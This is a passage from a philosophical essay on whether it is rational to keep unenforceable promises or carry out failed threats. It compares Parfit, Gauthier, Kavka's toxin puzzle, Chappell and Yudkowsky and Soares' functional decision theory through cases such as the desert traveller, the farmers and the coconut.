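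*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply published within days, compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can tell which companies would pay and, because attacking a company that refuses is costly, attacks only those. A company that never pays is almost never attacked. On the very rare occasion when the extortionist misjudges such a company, refusing to pay leads to a large loss, but the policy has otherwise served the company well. The post's author argues that critics look at the one bad case while defenders look at the whole policy, and doubts that the word "rational" settles who is right.

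The comparison makes refusing look sensible partly because a real company can expect more extortionists, and refusing now may deter them. MacAskill ruled out that reason by making his agent the last person in the universe, so her policy benefits her only in cases that didn't happen.

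## Whether it is rational to keep a promise that nobody can enforce

Parfit agreed that his stranded traveller would be better off if he were trustworthy, but did not conclude that it would be rational for him to pay once he was home. The Self-interest Theory (S) implies that paying would be irrational, because the man knows it would leave him worse off. But S also applies to acts that change a person's dispositions. It implies that if the man could have made himself trustworthy before his car broke down, it would have been irrational not to, because that would have been best for him.

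### Rational irrationality

Parfit thought a theory could have both implications without being refuted, and he called such cases "rational irrationality". S doesn't make being rational an aim in itself, so if becoming a bit irrational would make someone's life go better, S implies they should become so.

The clearest example is a robbery, which Parfit named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are fifteen minutes away. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe and hands over his gold within five minutes. Refusing is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold, because the robber would then have a reason to kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some. Soon he is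 reeling about the room and saying, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

The owner was rational to take the drug, but what the owner does under its influence is still irrational. The case is a counterexample to the tempting principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, it can't be irrational to act on it.

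Later in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit rejects S on grounds to do with time and personal identity, and he allows that we may be right to think it rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for us. The promise might, for instance, give the traveller a moral reason to pay, whatever his interests are. Parfit denies only that paying becomes rational because it was in the traveller's interests to be someone who pays.

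### Gauthier's two farmers

The philosopher David Gauthier defended roughly what Parfit denied. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, and the neighbour will help if she expects help in return. But once she has helped him, he would be better off not helping her. He is selling his farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter, and he doesn't care about the neighbour. She knows all this, so she doesn't help, and they both harvest alone.

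Gauthier thinks that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The argument goes like this:

1. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar, so he needs to give her a sincere assurance.
2. To give one, he must intend to honour it and believe that he will.
3. If he takes himself to be rational, he can't intend to do what he expects to have sufficient reason not to do.
4. Suppose his reasons come only from what each act will do for him from then on. He will then have sufficient reason not to return the help, so he can't give the assurance.
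5. He would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. He might end up doing both, but he can't choose them together, because choosing to give the assurance includes intending to keep it.
6. Of the courses of action he can choose as a whole, the best is to give the assurance and honour it. That is his reason to help when the time comes.

Parfit and Gauthier both think that a man who judges each act by its effects on him, and who can't lie, can't make the promise. Parfit concludes that the man would have to change, while Gauthier concludes that something must be wrong with judging acts that way, since it leaves the man worse off by his own standard.

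Gauthier argues that rationality, unlike physical weakness, doesn't limit which acts are possible for someone. He therefore rejects the objection that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do in this position. The farmer is able to return the help. He chooses among his possible acts based on his reasons, and the dispute is about what those reasons are.

On this view, a commitment binds an agent only if she still expects to do better by keeping it than if she had never made it. When it binds, she considers only the acts that fit with it and picks the best of them. The farmer should return the help, because harvesting together is better than harvesting alone. The traveller in the city should also pay, because he ends up with $999,000 and would have had nothing if he had been unable to promise.

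The test applies less clearly to the transparent Newcomb problem. The agent there gives nobody an assurance, and if she formed no intention before the prediction, she has no earlier commitment to honour. An FDT agent leaves the thousand behind even without such a commitment.

### Failed threats

In Gauthier's second farming story, the two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing because she knows the other needs the lane and would maintain it alone. He threatens to let it fall apart if she stops. Suppose he means it, and she stops anyway. Should he carry out the threat?

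| | Harvest | Lane |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer makes no commitment | He harvests alone (his worst outcome) | He maintains the lane alone (his second best) |
| He makes one and has to carry it out | They help each other (his second best) | Nobody maintains the lane (his worst) |

The farmer has to honour his assurance only after it has worked and the neighbour has helped him, but he has to carry out his threat only after it has failed. Letting the lane go would then leave him worse off than if he had never threatened, so he shouldn't do it. Because he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat. With this argument, Gauthier retracted his claim from the 1980s that it could be rational to carry out a nuclear threat that had failed to deter.

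The test also rules out some promises. Suppose that exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, and that harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising has an expected value of 6.4, so it is better than harvesting alone. But if the exchange turns out to be worth 0, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, and the test permits him to break it. The neighbour would help only if he were sure to reciprocate, so he loses her help. An updateless agent would keep the promise even in the unlucky case, because she would still base her choice on the expected value of 6.4.

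Gauthier recovers some of these cases by letting agents commit to general policies. For example, a firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. A costly retaliation can pass the test if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. He rules out "apocalyptic" threats, where carrying out the threat would leave the agent worse off than if it had never adopted the policy. He also concedes that no account of reasons will make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in it.

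### The coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit argues against the more general idea that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. He finished the paper in 1994 and was responding to other work by Gauthier, but some of his objections also apply to *Assure and Threaten*.

Two people are on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has become a threat-fulfiller and aims to make the other his slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The other's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, which he manages to do. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

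Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the man to refuse to give up the coconut and die, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition. Gauthier later required that the man still have reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. A fatal threat would usually rule this out, so Parfit adds that the man would have died some time ago without the disposition. It has therefore done him more good than harm, even if he now dies because of it. Parfit also supposes that a rescue party has landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should refuse.

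The test in *Assure and Threaten* seems to give the same result. If the man refuses and dies, he has still done better than if he had never committed himself to ignoring threats, because without that commitment he would have died sooner.

Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for the agent. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But this reply would undermine the case for keeping promises because, as Parfit points out, trustworthiness is useful mainly while people are making an agreement. When the time comes to keep it, someone who could break it quickly and secretly would be better off without the disposition, unless he was negotiating another agreement at the time. The traveller is in this position as soon as he gets home.

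MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, finds a similar difficulty in Gauthier's own theories and calls it the reversion problem. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would gain by replacing his intention to help with an intention not to. His desires haven't changed, so the reasoning that favoured the first intention now favours the second, and the neighbour can foresee this. MacIntosh's remedy is for the farmer to change his desires so that he cares more about keeping promises than about his original goals, and therefore most wants to return the help. This would work, but it comes close to Parfit's position, since the farmer gets the help by becoming a different kind of person from the one in the puzzle.

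### How far the counterexamples bear on promises

The drug case applies only partly to promises. Gauthier objected that the owner's crazy acts do some good, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the owner take the drug and already knows what it does. The owner still beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but these acts don't help him and are only side effects of a useful state. The driver in the desert, by contrast, offers the lift because he expects the traveller to pay. So someone could agree that the owner's acts are irrational and still hold that a person should do a particular act if he benefited from the prediction that he would do it.

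The coconut case is a better test of that narrower principle, because the bomber normally leaves the islander alone after predicting that he would ignore a threat, but this time the prediction has not protected the islander. The traveller at the cash machine, by contrast, has already got what he made his promise to get. One can therefore consistently think that the traveller should pay and that the islander should hand over the coconut.

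Another of Parfit's arguments applies to promises as directly as to threats. Gauthier originally argued that S implies we should believe that keeping costly promises is rational, because believing this would be better for us. He took this to show that the belief was correct. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with the reply. If S is true, the belief is false, because S implies that keeping such promises is irrational. If S is false, the belief might be true, but the fact that S implies we should hold it is no evidence for it. A useful belief can easily be false, as it would be if a demon rewarded people for believing that only a man called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally.

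This defeats the original argument, but *Assure and Threaten* starts not from S but from the aim that one's life go well. Gauthier asks which way of deliberating best serves that aim, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. He counts an act as rational if that way of deliberating supports it. The comparison with useful false beliefs assumes that acts have a standard independent of deliberation, as beliefs have truth, and Gauthier denies this. He admits that the opposing view is consistent but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when an alternative is available. Parfit doesn't see this as a defect, since on any good theory someone could be rewarded for being irrational.

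### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's paper among the forerunners of FDT and use a similar argument. CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves in advance, if they could, to pay the driver or to leave the thousand behind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Doing so also saves the trouble and expense of binding oneself.

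Gauthier makes the same point with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if he believes that she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning that would make her miserably ill for a day. He is very good at reading intentions, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. If there were no easier way to convince him, it would be worth her while to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth set to release the toxin at eight. Gauthier thinks it would be better still for her to decide to drink it, because she would avoid the night on the couch.

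The usual reply is that being tied down leaves her no choice in the morning, whereas if she is free, she can pour the toxin away and keep the million. The philosopher David Lewis took this line on nuclear deterrence, agreeing that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denying that it would be rational to retaliate. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit sided with Lewis, arguing that the intention or disposition is enough for such a policy to succeed and that the acts are unwelcome side-effects. A person can think it best overall that he will perform them and still think them irrational.

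How well this describes the traveller depends on what the driver can detect. If the driver detects a sincere intention to pay, which the traveller might later drop, the payment looks like a side-effect. If the driver is nearly always right about who will pay, very few travellers get the lift without paying, and it is harder to separate the useful disposition from the costly act.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can modify itself would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind, and they count this against CDT. By Parfit's reasoning, this is not an objection, because the self-interest theory (S) also implies that people should sometimes make themselves disposed to act irrationally.

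### The argument from greater winnings

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from the fact that FDT agents end up richer. They ask whether parents should hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter, in case she comes to believe the correct theory and does worse as a result.

Causal decision theorists have long replied that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell gives the example of a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is too rational. Being irrational would be an advantage, but this wouldn't make irrational choices any more sensible. He also disputes Yudkowsky's principle that a rational agent never envies someone else's mere choice. According to Chappell, the two-boxer doesn't envy the one-boxer's choice. She wishes she had had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her, and had then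 taken both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that how people reach their decisions makes no difference to the predictor. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, though they have no formal definition. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but the demon's test is not. Commenters on Chappell's post give much the same reply.

But Chappell also has a version of Parfit's island that this reply doesn't address. Tom, who always carries out his threats, straps on a bomb and tells his neighbour Joe to shine his shoes or die with him. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom sees this and leaves him alone, until a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten Joe again. Joe ignores him and they both die. Tom was responding to what Joe would do, so the problem seems fair, but Chappell still thinks Joe's last decision was disastrously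 foolish.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result in a case of their own. A blackmailer runs a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer misjudged her. She would start paying once the error rate passed 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

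So FDT doesn't treat failed threats as a separate category, although Gauthier tried to. If a mistaken threat is rare enough, an FDT agent in Joe's place lets the bomb go off, for the same reason that she pays the driver. Someone who finds this unacceptable has reason to reject FDT, but can still pay the driver for Gauthier's reasons or simply because they promised.

The winnings also depend on how the predictor works. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a more realistic Newcomb problem, in which the predictor bases its forecast on the categories people belong to, as in MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English. FDT agents, like CDT agents, take both boxes in this problem, so the paper argues that if being poorer counts against CDT, it counts equally against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the problem unfair because the money depends on the agent's category.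 But then FDT agents' record of winning more covers only problems where the forecast depends on the agent's decision, and causal decision theorists have never accepted that this kind of dependence should guide choice.

Even with a predictor of the right kind, the two sides disagree about which travellers to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares count everyone who was in the desert, including those who died there, and in that group those who would pay do far better on average. A critic who thinks the traveller should act on what he now knows counts only those who have reached the city, where those who refuse are $1,000 richer.
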